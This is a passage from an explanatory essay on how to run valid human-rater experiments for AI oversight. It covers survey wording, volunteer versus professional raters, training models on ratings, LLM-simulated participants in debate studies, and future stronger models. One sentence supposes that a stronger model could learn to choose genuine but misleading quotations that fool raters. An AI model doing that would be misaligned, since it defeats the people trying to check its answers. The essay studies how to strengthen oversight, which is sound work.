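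Researchers can guard against this by reporting accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as signal detection separates hits from false alarms. They can also make half the answers wrong, so that a rater who always copies the model scores only 50%. This makes the test clearer but less realistic, because raters who notice how often the model fails will trust it less than they would in ordinary work.

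The wording of a question can also threaten validity. In 1941 Donald Rugg found that 46% of Americans would forbid public speeches against democracy, but 62% would not allow them, although the two questions ask for the same decision. "Is this answer safe?" and "Is this answer unsafe?" may likewise give inconsistent results. Survey researchers also avoid asking two questions in one. A rater asked whether an answer is "accurate and polite" cannot report that it is accurate but rude. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so asking raters to choose between two answers is usually better than asking "Do you agree that answer A is better?"

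An easy precaution is to have about ten people think aloud while they answer, and explain in their own words what the question means. This would probably have exposed the judge's misunderstanding in the computer science debate before it decided the result.

### Volunteers and professional raters

Most studies recruit people from online platforms who take part for an hour or less. Carro and colleagues used Prolific and accepted people whose first language was English and whose past work had a 95% approval rate. Professional raters may work from long guidelines for months, and may lose their job if a supervisor dislikes their answers.

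Practice alone can change an experiment's result. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, showing raters evidence stopped helping them as they gained experience. A short study with beginners could therefore lead researchers to adopt a form of help that soon stops working.

Recchia and colleagues made their second experiment somewhat closer to professional conditions than their first. The first used 192 people from Prolific, who answered four questions each. For the second, they hired freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task, paid them more, and gave them about 20 minutes to research each question. Because they changed the people, pay, time and task together, comparing the two experiments does not show how much the choice of participants matters.

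A developer can answer that question directly by running the same experiment on volunteers and on its own professional raters. Including the raters need not take much extra work, because they are already on the job and the developer only has to give half of them the new form. If the method adds 7 points among volunteers and 1 point among the raters, the developer should rely on the raters' result.

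### Measuring the trained model

Developers want better ratings mainly because they should produce a better model. The study should therefore train a separate model on each group's ratings, with the same settings and number of ratings, and test both models on new questions with known answers.

The model may improve more or less than the ratings do. If writing down evidence only prevents careless slips, buying more ordinary ratings might produce an equally good model. But if it stops raters from trusting a confident tone, the model could improve by more than 7 points, because training magnifies biases that raters share.

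The effect could also be too small to detect without a large test. Even reversing a tenth of the labels lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model by less than one percentage point. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 81% takes about 25,000 test answers from each model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions.

Chance affects training as well as testing, so one model per group is not enough. The developer can train several models per group, each on a random selection of that group's raters. If models from the same group differ as much as models from different groups, the study has not shown that the new way of asking improves the model.

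### Simulated participants

Language models can also stand in for human raters, at a fraction of the cost. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from models and 507 from people. In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues reported that a language model trained on over 10 million choices from psychology experiments predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. But predicting choices in familiar kinds of experiment does not show that a model will make the same mistakes as people when it judges AI.

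Evidence from studies of debate is discouraging for the use of AI judges as stand-ins for people. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a true general belief about a subject and others to hold a false one, to imitate people who start out right or wrong. For human judges, debate corrected far more mistakes than it caused. The AI judges with false beliefs reacted in quite different ways.

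| AI judge told to hold a false belief | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

A researcher who simulated people with Gemini would conclude that debate corrects false beliefs, but with GPT-5.2 they would conclude that it entrenches them. When the models were not assigned a belief, they were right 85–92% of the time before the debate began, so they also could not stand in for people who knew little about the subject.

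The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Carro and colleagues were studying AI judges as supervisors, not as substitutes for participants. They told the judges to keep to an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and the models may have differed in which instruction they followed.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. With the help of a debate, they were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The researchers count this in favour of AI judges as supervisors. But the AI judges would be poor substitutes for people in an experiment on human error, because the gap of 8.4 points is larger than the 7-point effect that the study of written evidence was designed to detect. Adding simulated participants would not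 reduce this gap. With 75,000 independent judgements, a researcher could measure the simulated judges' accuracy to within half a point and still overestimate people's accuracy by about 8 points.

Simulated participants are still useful for rehearsing a study, for example to find contradictory instructions or errors in the analysis program. A researcher who wants to use them for more than rehearsal should first record the simulated results for about ten experiments, then run the same experiments on people and check how often the two agree on the direction and size of the effect.

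### Stronger models and closed pipelines

A method that helps people judge today's models may fail with stronger ones. Irving and Askell accept that this problem is fundamental, because nobody can experiment on systems that do not exist yet. They hope that comparisons between methods will hold for longer than absolute results, since one method may remain better than another even when both have become less accurate.

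That hope is reasonable but uncertain, because a stronger model could remove the better method's advantage. If writing down evidence helps raters because the model's false answers lack good quotations, it will stop helping once the model learns to pick genuine quotations that mislead. People's habits also change as they get used to working with AI, although Irving and Askell say that algorithms may change but "humans will not". Researchers can detect a shrinking advantage early by running the same experiment with a weak, a medium and a strong model. If the gain from writing down evidence falls from 10 points to 7 and then to 3, they should not expect it to hold for the next model.

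A method's failure in an experiment is better evidence of how it will work with future models than its success. If raters using the method can't detect a weak model's mistakes, they are unlikely to detect those of a more persuasive model.

A more practical obstacle is access, since outsiders seldom know how a company words its questions, trains its raters or filters their answers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the UK institute's fund, that research requiring frontier models and large amounts of computing is often difficult for independent researchers. The fund can give researchers computing time and credits for using models, according to UK AISI, but these do not let anyone experiment on a company's raters.

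Outsiders can still test general claims with open models and raters they hire themselves. If written evidence helps lawyers, programmers and nurses in three separate studies, it will probably help a company's raters too, although the size of the gain may differ. To measure that gain, the company has to run the experiment itself. It could let outside researchers plan the experiment and analyse the results without seeing its prompts or model. It could also agree beforehand to publish the results whether or not the method works.
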